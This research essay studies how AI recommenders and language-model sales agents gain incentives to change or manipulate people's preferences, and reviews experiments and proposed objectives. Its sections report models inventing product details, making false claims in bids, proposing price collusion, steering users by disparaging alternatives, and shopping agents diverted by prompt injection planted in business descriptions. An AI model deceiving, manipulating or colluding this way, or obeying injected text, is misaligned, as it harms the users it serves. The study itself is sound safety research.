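In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offer a way to look for these incentives without knowing how large each effect is. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For a recommender system, one arrow runs from the posts it chooses to the user's opinions, and another runs from those opinions to clicks, which the system is scored on.

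They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its score. Such a path makes the incentive possible, but whether the incentive exists in a particular case depends on the numbers.

In the recommender example, the designer could remove the path by scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than on actual clicks. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but that change would no longer affect the score. Because the predictions must reflect the user's original preferences, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the separate model to predict how people would respond to each post if it were the only one they saw.

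A willingness-to-pay maximiser with a current-taste score has a path from its campaign through Nadia's tastes to what she would pay. An initial-taste score removes that path, but if it is also a level score, another path runs from the bus timetable through her outside option to her willingness to pay. The designer would have to find and remove every such path.

Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them either. A system that shows Nadia cycling videos because she already likes them may still make her keener on cycling, though it has no incentive to choose the videos that would do so most effectively.

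### Selection among short-sighted learners

A system can also influence people without planning ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that change the data they will later receive, for example by changing who uses a service or what those users like. They call an incentive *present* if changing the data would improve the learner's score, and *revealed* if the learner would tend to pick up this behaviour with enough training. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect if the learner is too weak or has too little data.

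One of their tests is a simple game. On each turn, the learner can give up half a point to gain a full point on the next turn. The learner trains only on its reward for the current turn, so it should never make this investment, and ordinary learners almost never did.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Now the learners often invested, though none of them had started to look ahead. A learner that happened to invest had a higher score when the procedure compared them, so the procedure copied it. This happened more often in larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner.

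It happened even when the procedure compared learners after every turn, because a learner that invests now probably invested on the last turn too and is already getting the benefit. Q-learning, a standard method, made a similar mistake without any selection between learners. Although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, it invested 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. So a designer can't assume that a system is short-sighted just because it was set up to be.

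A company could easily set up this kind of selection by accident. Suppose an online shop trains 20 versions of a shopping assistant on each day's sales, gives each version its own customers for three months, and keeps the version with the highest sales at the end. If one version happens to chat a lot about cycling clubs, its customers may be spending more by the third month. The shop would then keep that version, even if nobody had noticed the chat about clubs.

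Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between environments, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. The shop could do the same by reassigning its customers every day. The method worked well in the simple games but not in a simulated news service, where readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw.

In that simulation, selection made the recommenders more accurate but also produced larger changes in readers' interests and in which readers used the service. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training. If a weak system passes a test for this behaviour, that is therefore little evidence that a stronger one would.

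The theory of performative prediction, the study of predictions that affect what they predict, helps explain the difference between changing people and aiming to change them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of ordinary learning algorithms settles at a point where the model fits the population it has produced. Such an algorithm might change people a great deal before it settles, but it doesn't select among the populations it could produce.

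*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that a learner that takes its own effect on people into account may push the population's average to an extreme. Outcomes are easier to predict when the average is extreme. If half of a shop's customers buy something, the best single forecast has an average squared error of 0.25, but if 90% buy, the error is 0.09.

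### Simulated users

Two older experiments used simulated users to test whether reinforcement learning would learn this kind of influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented tastes as points on a circle. All users started near the same point, and their tastes then drifted towards what they expected the recommender to show them, by a rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

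The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which considered only the user's next choice, with one that planned over the whole interaction of ten rounds.

| Total value of what users chose | Short-sighted | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

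The long-horizon recommender got about 30% more engagement, but users ended up with choices that were worth nothing to them, judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would.

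In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated five users who each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

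The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the posts finding out what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, before showing them left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist what they already liked, because it couldn't make them keener.

This works like Nadia's campaign, but with clicks instead of pounds. Suppose eight right-wing posts raise a left-wing user's click rate from 40% to 75%. The system loses about 2.4 clicks while showing those eight posts, then gains about 5.3 over the last 15 posts.

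Surprisingly, the polarising strategy earned about the same reward as a crude alternative, which chose the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source. The alternative may have polarised users slightly, but only by chance. Although polarising users gained it little, the learning system arrived at that strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A designer therefore can't rely on a small gain to keep a system from learning to influence users.

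The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. They avoided the deep-learning version, which is closer to what companies use, because it might have settled on a good policy that left users' opinions alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the score rewarded influencing users than that a commercial system would learn to do so.

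### Evidence from real people

Kasirzadeh and Evans also suggest defining whether training has made a system act on the incentive by comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users wanted. This comparison is easy in a simulation but impossible on a real platform, because nobody can stop people's wants from changing. Recent experiments on real people test narrower questions.

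The most revealing experiment may be one that Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) ran on a large short-video platform, described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Among users who got this treatment, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

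Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that these users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity videos. So a week of unusual data was enough for a commercial system to find a lasting way to increase use, contrary to the campaign's purpose.

They argue, though, that the system discovered a taste rather than created one, and they support this with evidence about what the feed showed afterwards and which users responded. But some people may have come to like celebrity videos by seeing more of them, and this is hard to rule out from viewing records. Even if people already had the taste, they may not want a system to serve it in the middle of the night.

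Other experiments show that such systems can change people, but not that they were trained to do so. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed made people use X more and shifted their political opinions to be more conservative.

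Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). One possible reason is that people on the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, which would stay in their feed afterwards. If influence lasts like this, experiments that only switch a system off will miss much of it. Lasting effects also make influence more profitable, as with Nadia's campaign. But nothing in the experiment suggests that X's algorithm moved people to the right because conservative users were more valuable to X.

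In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had a single conversation with one.

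At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people felt sadder about parting from the relationship-seeking versions, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no clear benefit to their psychological or social health.

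This resembles Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking, and a willingness-to-pay maximiser would gain from the wanting. The researchers chose how the model behaved, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would have produced that behaviour. But Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones scored higher on relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers often train models on people's immediate reactions, which in this experiment overstated how engaging people would find the behaviour later. Selection for short-term appeal could explain the trend, but so could other changes in how companies build models.

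Longer experiments would help, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit research on real users. Some researchers now use language models to simulate users instead. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated viewers who were recommended only action and horror films gave those genres higher ratings, mainly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This is weak evidence about people, since a language model may just be reproducing what it has read about human behaviour.

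### Why a system might never learn to do it

Stuart Russell has claimed that click-maximising algorithms change people to make them more predictable. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) called this claim "pretty bold and surprising". There are good reasons to doubt that algorithms easily change people in this way.

A system that learns from sales would get a weak signal. It would face the same noise as the retailers in Lewis and Rao's experiments, and it would also have to work out which of hundreds of messages, some sent months earlier, had led to a purchase. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes this problem for a recommender system, where information about whether users keep coming back is scarce, arrives late and is hard to connect to any one recommendation.

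Engineers are finding ways around this. The same work trained the recommender on signals that appear sooner, such as whether a user explores related content, and this raised long-term use in live tests. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender with one model that predicts whether a person will try a recommended item and another that forecasts how strong a listening habit they will form. The system doesn't have to learn that habits are valuable, because engineers built that into the design. Many listeners may be glad of the habit, but the same method would work for habits they regret.

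Another reason for doubt is that many AI systems get no reward for later effects. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most methods for training and evaluating language models still assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If a developer trains an assistant only on ratings of single conversations, Nadia's spending next month can't affect its training. This weakens the incentive for slow persuasion, but it also means the developer probably won't notice if her tastes change.

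Competition could also make persuasion less worthwhile. If half of Nadia's extra enthusiasm benefits other repair shops, the campaign brings in only £1 a month and takes 13 months to break even instead of seven. Krueger and colleagues used the same principle when they moved learners between environments. Rival campaigns might also make the effect fade faster. But competition gives little protection against a system that supplies most of what Nadia buys, since that system would keep nearly all of the benefit. And if companies with more persuasive systems grow faster, competition could select for persuasion.

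These obstacles matter most for a system that has to learn persuasion from sales data. A language model has already learned a lot from human writing about how people sell things, so even a weak reward might be enough to make it use those methods.

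## What language models do when trained or told to sell

Researchers have begun to test how language models sell, either by training them on buyers' choices or by telling them to promote a product. These experiments measure sales, profits or stated choices, which are only proxies for willingness to pay.

If Nadia buys a bicycle after talking to a chatbot, she may already have been willing to pay the price. The chatbot might instead have made her keener on cycling, told her that the brakes were new when they weren't, or criticised another bicycle she was considering. Only making her keener on cycling would create a want, but the sales record would look the same in every case.

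Most of the studies count purchases or false statements, so they are better evidence that models can redirect or mislead buyers than that models can create new wants.

### Training on simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches. They gave each model descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon and told it to stay true to them. The model wrote two pitches for each product. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, who read both pitches and chose which product to buy.

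El and Zou used these choices to train models in two ways. The first method trained the model on whichever pitch most customers preferred, and the second also trained it to predict the customers' comments on the pitches. El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
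|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's headline is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is how far Llama's win rate exceeded 50% after training on choices only, not a 6.3% rise in purchases. The 14% comes from the other version of Llama, whose misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 of 1,024 pitches.

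Even that small rise is uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than a third under both methods, but its pitches hardly sold any better.

Stronger evidence comes from a second version of the experiment, which described the customers by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama, trained on choices and comments, won 57.1% of contests. Its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 more misleading pitches in 1,024, and was higher in all three checks.

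In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training on customers' comments, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. Nobody had told it to invent details. Rewarding a model for sales can evidently teach it to do this, but the effect was small and varied between models.

El and Zou also rewarded the models for likes on social media posts. After training on choices and comments, Qwen added figures that weren't in the original news story to 4.8% of its posts, up from 1.7%. Llama did so in 5.5% of its posts, down from 7.8%.

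To test whether the sales training would work on people, El and Zou showed 38 readers pairs of pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from the untrained Llama and the other from the version trained on choices and comments. The readers said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is very close to the result with simulated customers. But nobody spent any money, and 925 answers from 38 people are weaker evidence than one answer each from 925 people.

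A win rate also doesn't show how much anyone's willingness to pay changed. If everyone would pay £40 for a pair of headphones after reading one pitch and £41 after reading the other, the second pitch would win every contest, even though each customer would pay only £1 more. The simulated customers also had to choose one of the two products, so the experiment couldn't show whether a better pitch would persuade people to buy headphones when they would otherwise have bought none.

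### Agents that bid, bargain and trade

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language model agents bid against each other for a job in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, what the work would cost and how long it would take. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bids.

In tests of six models, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of the sessions when each agent made a single bid and its instructions didn't mention deception. Telling the agents they could deceive made them do so more often but hardly helped them win.

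The agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions, without any retraining of the model. After one round, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when the rules allowed deception, and it made more false claims. A company could get a similar effect by letting a sales agent keep notes on what works.

This deceives the client without changing what it wants, which is a finished job. The client is willing to pay for a bid because it has a false belief about who can do the job. An initial-taste score that corrected for false beliefs would give the agent no credit for this, but somebody would have to check the agent's claims. The client was also a language model, which may have been easier to fool than a company spending its own money.

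Persuasion can work for buyers too. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised the emotions a buyer's AI agent expressed while haggling over goods such as furniture and cars. They tried many sequences of emotions, kept the ones that saved the buyer the most money in the fewest rounds, and combined and varied them to produce new ones. The resulting agents saved more than agents with no emotional instructions or a single fixed emotion.

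The sellers were language models, so this may not work on people. A lower price doesn't change how much the buyer values a sofa, so a willingness-to-pay maximiser would be indifferent to the price as long as the sale went ahead.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 20 simulations in which agents ran competing vending machines for up to a year. Each agent started with $500, was told to run its business profitably, and was scored on its profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

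The agents sent one another 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of these as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. False claims made up about two-thirds of the misaligned emails. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when their stock was low or when the recipient had recently sent them one.

Many of the false claims may have been careless. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of cases, they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The main analysis found no false claim where the agent's recorded reasoning clearly confirmed an intention to mislead. The reasoning was recorded only in summary, though, so some intentions could have been missed.

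Some agents did propose fixing prices. One suggested that its rivals all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. This makes sense for an agent scored on profit, but not for a willingness-to-pay maximiser, because it shuts out customers who would pay less than $3 for water but more than it costs to supply. Experiments that reward profit can therefore exaggerate some of the harm to expect from a willingness-to-pay maximiser, even if they are informative about its other incentives.

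### Can a shopping agent resist a sales pitch?

People might protect themselves from persuasive sellers by having an AI agent shop for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where some agents bought restaurant meals or building work for customers and others represented businesses.

Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews or warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Some used *prompt injection*, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it, in this case to choose that business.

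Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact results mainly record how agents performed in 2025. They also show that resistance varied a great deal between models in use at the same time.

All the models also usually accepted the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims, always took the first offer in some tests. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

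When the agents' search tool returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues decided in advance what each customer wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and how much it was worth to them. A dishonest restaurant could trick the agent into buying the wrong meal, but it couldn't change what the customer wanted or how much they valued it. The experiment therefore measures how well agents serve fixed wants.

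That limitation points to an advantage of shopping agents. If Nadia sends an agent to find a second-hand bicycle for under £200, she doesn't see the adverts for racing bikes. But this helps only if she already knows what she wants and the agent isn't trying to sell her something itself.

### Adverts written for one kind of person

Language models can also write adverts for people with different personalities. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 to write iPhone adverts for people who were, for example, outgoing or reserved. In the larger of two experiments, 471 people rated which adverts were more effective.

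More extraverted people tended to prefer the adverts written for extraverts. The adverts for open-minded and conscientious people worked similarly, but those for agreeable people didn't. Telling participants that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no clear difference.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared adverts by AI with adverts by human experts. In a test with 400 people, adverts tailored to personality were about equally popular, and people chose the AI's 51.1% of the time. When the adverts used general principles of persuasion instead, people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. Some people chose the AI's advert even when they correctly guessed that an AI had made it.

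These results show that a model can cheaply produce adverts that people like at least as much as an expert's. But someone can prefer one iPhone advert to another without becoming willing to pay more for an iPhone.

### Books that a chatbot was told to promote

A better test lets people choose something and then offers them money instead. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran this kind of test with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

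The chatbots used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some chatbots only listed the sponsored books first, while others had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
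| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

The chatbot that openly pushed the sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, compared with the search page. Warnings and labels made no statistically significant difference. Only 22% of the people who talked to this chatbot without labels said they had noticed any bias. The five models were about equally persuasive.

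This is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect choices. To see whether people valued the books more, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but persuasion had a much larger effect on which book people chose than on whether they valued it at more than $1.

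The stakes were low. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, but most people preferred $1 to the book they had picked, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. People are probably easier to steer between books they barely want than between cars.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots produced real conviction, because people who had been persuaded kept their books as often as everyone else. This could have happened in at least two ways, and the reader would keep the book in both. Suppose a reader left alone would have chosen a book worth $1.20 to them, but the chatbot steers them to a sponsored book. If the sponsored book was already worth $1.20 to them, the chatbot only redirected their choice. If it was worth 80 cents and the chatbot raised that to $1.20, the chatbot created 40 cents of demand.

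Researchers could tell these apart by asking similar readers what they would pay for the same book after seeing only its ordinary description. The existing experiment provides weaker evidence. After the researchers told people which books were sponsored and let them reconsider, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by only about one point in the search group. Some of the value may therefore have depended on trusting the chatbot's advice, although people may also have given up a book they still liked because they were annoyed at being manipulated.

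The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but whether people chose a sponsored book was more closely associated with how the chatbot treated the other books. People were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and to none of the sponsored ones than if it treated them all alike. Flat, brief descriptions of the unsponsored books had nearly as strong an association.

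These figures don't prove that disparaging the alternatives caused the choices, because each model chose its own methods as the conversation went on. But the pattern resembles the campaign that made the lake seem shabby. A level score for the sponsored books would reward a chatbot for disparaging the alternatives.

Outright false claims were rare. Most of these conversations might therefore pass a test for deception like El and Zou's, even though they changed what more than a third of people chose. A chatbot can steer someone just by describing one book with enthusiasm and another in a single dull sentence.

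The researchers told these models to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model rewarded for sales would learn to do so. Each person also had only one conversation. A chatbot that talked to someone every week could learn their tastes, but it might also lose their trust.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people want over weeks. Their experiment varied how eager chatbots were to form relationships. People found relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than those that avoided relationships, but this advantage shrank as attachment grew.

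On a 100-point scale, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more, after adjusting for how much they wanted it at the start. A single conversation had no clear effect on their desire for companionship a month later, so the change seems to need repeated use. The relationship-seeking versions weren't rated as more helpful, and people felt less understood by their chatbot over the weeks.

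For 23% of people, attachment to the chatbot rose while enjoyment of it fell. This happened to about one more person in every 23 with the relationship-seeking versions, and to about one more in every 11 when people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics.

At the end of the study, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had had only one conversation, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random.

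People became most attached at about half the maximum warmth the researchers tested, and the warmest version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum. A system that kept whichever level of warmth made people most reluctant to leave could settle at about the halfway level.

This comes closer to creating a want than anything in the sales experiments, because people wanted more AI companionship than they otherwise would have. But they didn't say what they would pay for it. The researchers also set the number of conversations, so the experiment can't show whether attachment would make people spend more time with a chatbot.

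### How chatbot makers earn money

Companies that make chatbots increasingly have a financial interest in what their users buy. Google introduced adverts in its AI search summaries in 2024. OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in 2025 and began testing adverts there in 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

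When OpenAI launched the checkout, it said merchants would pay a fee on completed purchases and that this would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. It also said adverts would be labelled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. If a company keeps promises like these, its adverts may work much like ordinary ones. In the book experiment, a chatbot that did no more than list sponsored books first was hardly more effective than a search page that did the same. The large effect appeared when the chatbot favoured the sponsor in what it wrote.

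How a company charges affects what it gains from persuasion. Suppose its chatbot is helping someone choose between a £40 kettle and a £60 one. If the company earns a 5% commission, it makes £2 from the cheaper kettle and £3 from the more expensive one, so it gains by making people willing to spend more. If the maker of one kettle pays £4 for every customer who chooses it, the company gains by steering customers to that kettle, even if nobody wants a kettle more than before.

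A subscription gives the company a reason to raise what people would pay for the chatbot itself. The company could do this by improving the chatbot's advice about kettles or by making the chatbot harder to leave. None of these arrangements is the same as maximising total willingness to pay, but commissions and subscriptions both reward some of the same behaviour.

A company's income is also different from the score used to train its models. OpenAI sells adverts, but that is no evidence that it trains ChatGPT to increase spending. Income and training would be linked if a company trained a model on purchases, or compared several versions and kept the one that sold most, like the online shop with 20 shopping assistants.

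Neither would be difficult. Each of El and Zou's training runs on the small open models took only an hour or two on one graphics processor. They also used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini to sell, though the service blocked their attempt to train it to win votes.

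## Changes to the objective that would weaken the incentive

An initial-taste score would keep willingness to pay as the goal but remove much of the reward for persuasion. If Nadia would pay £200 for the bicycle before the system has any contact with her, supplying it scores £200 however a campaign changes her tastes. Since the campaign costs money, the system does better without it.

This doesn't block the other ways of raising willingness to pay, so the developer would also need to score change from a fixed starting point. Even then, the system could favour richer people, and distributional weights only partly correct for that.

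The main drawback of scoring the system by people's original tastes is that those tastes may be bad or out of date. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in". If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his tastes, the system would score best by showing him conspiracy theories and, if he lost interest, by converting him again. Asking Bob for his views every year might not help, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would say he liked being one.

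Scoring a system on people's initial tastes can even reward it for keeping them from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever job they do. One player starts out caring only about delivering soup. A robot partner scored on that initial taste would gain by keeping the player away from the onions, in case the player started to like handling them. Similarly, a system that sold bicycles could gain by keeping Nadia from finding out she likes running.

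### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in several small models. Bob's is one of them, and these are three others:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it.
- A reader enjoys clickbait at first, but it makes them lose trust in what they see.
- Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them.

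The table shows what the best-scoring system does under seven of the objectives if Bob, Derek, Diana and the reader start with their original tastes.

| Tastes used for the score | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows clickbait only at the last step | Nudges her |
| Final tastes | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Shows real news | Nudges her |
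| Initial tastes | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Always shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Tastes at the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait until trust is gone | Leaves her alone |
| Tastes they would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Always shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Tastes at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows real news | Leaves her alone |
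| All possible tastes must approve | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows real news | Leaves her alone |

The eighth objective uses whichever tastes the designer believes are the right ones, so its results depend on that choice.

Every objective in the table treats Bob and Diana the same way, because their models have the same mathematical structure. An objective that gets Diana off the sofa also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The last two avoid all the obvious harm but never help Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

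These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer already knows everyone's tastes and how those tastes change, so better data would not remove the problem.

### Approval before and after

Under the most cautious of these objectives, a plan is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of tastes a person might come to have.

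A simpler version would require approval only under people's initial and final tastes. It would forbid the good that costs £1 and is worth £5 only after persuasion, because supplying it loses £1 under people's initial tastes. It would still forbid the good if persuasion made it worth £500.

Persuasion can still pass if it is combined with supplying something people already want. Suppose people initially value the good at £2 and persuading them costs 50p. A plan to persuade them and supply the good then gains 50p by their initial tastes and £3.50 by their final ones, so it passes.

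Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition. The system must reject a plan if some alternative does better by one set of tastes and no worse by any other. Supplying the good without persuasion gains £1 by the initial tastes and £4 by the final ones. That is better by both than the plan with persuasion, so the system has to leave the persuasion out.

The rule blocks rewards for manufactured wants, but it also blocks the string-quartet course. The full version, which takes into account all the tastes a person might come to have, is stricter. If a system *could* talk Nadia into hating bicycles, her possible tastes include that hatred, and the rule might stop the system from selling her a bicycle. A more persuasive system would then be allowed to do less, which may be sensible but would make it hard to sell things.

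Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action can pass, the designer should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all.

### Penalising changes that would not have happened anyway

People's tastes change even without AI, so a designer might penalise only the change that the system causes. This needs a *baseline*, an estimate of how tastes would have developed without the system.

In a simulated experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for users' choices. The scores were based on users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and a baseline, which was the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

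Engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-horizon recommender that had no such penalty, falling from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a considerable loss for a company that earns money from engagement. But the value of users' choices rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by their initial tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by the baseline tastes.

A real company can't see its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The penalty still worked well when they trained the recommender on users simulated by this model. However, for the recommender without a penalty, the model overestimated the value of users' choices, as judged by their baseline tastes, at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so it could help a designer choose between two systems, but its estimates might wrongly reassure a designer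 who is evaluating only one.

The same sum shows another weakness when applied to the £5 good. If nobody would have come to want the good without persuasion, supplying it scores +£4 by people's tastes at the time, −£1 by their initial tastes and −£1 by the baseline tastes. The total is +£2, so the system still persuades people to want it. If persuasion could raise the good's value only to £2.50, the total would be −£0.50 and the system wouldn't persuade anyone. The penalty therefore stops only weak persuasion. Doubling the weight on the two fixed sets of tastes would reduce the total for the £5 good to zero, but the total would be positive again if persuasion could raise the good's value above £5.

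Someone also has to define the baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the tastes people would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely, but nobody can observe those tastes. A video site could use random recommendations as a rough substitute. If a system supplies most of what a town buys, the baseline without it might be a town with hardly any shops. Nadia would also still see other companies' adverts without the system, so her baseline tastes may already reflect manipulation.

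*Constructive Alignment* distinguishes several layers of preference, from momentary wants to goals, identity and lasting values. A designer could penalise changes to lasting values more than changes to momentary wants. Making Nadia prefer blue bicycles to red ones seems much less serious than changing what she thinks a good life is.

### Removing tastes from the path to the score

A designer can also let tastes change but give the system no credit for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for anything they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method scores an action $a$ as

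$$\text{score}(a) = U(a,\, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, such as doing nothing, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state that the delicate things would have been in after the default action. The system gets credit for everything else that $a$ does.

The designer would work out what Nadia would pay for the bicycle if her tastes had developed without the system. Better brakes would still raise the score, but an advert that makes cycling look enviable would not.

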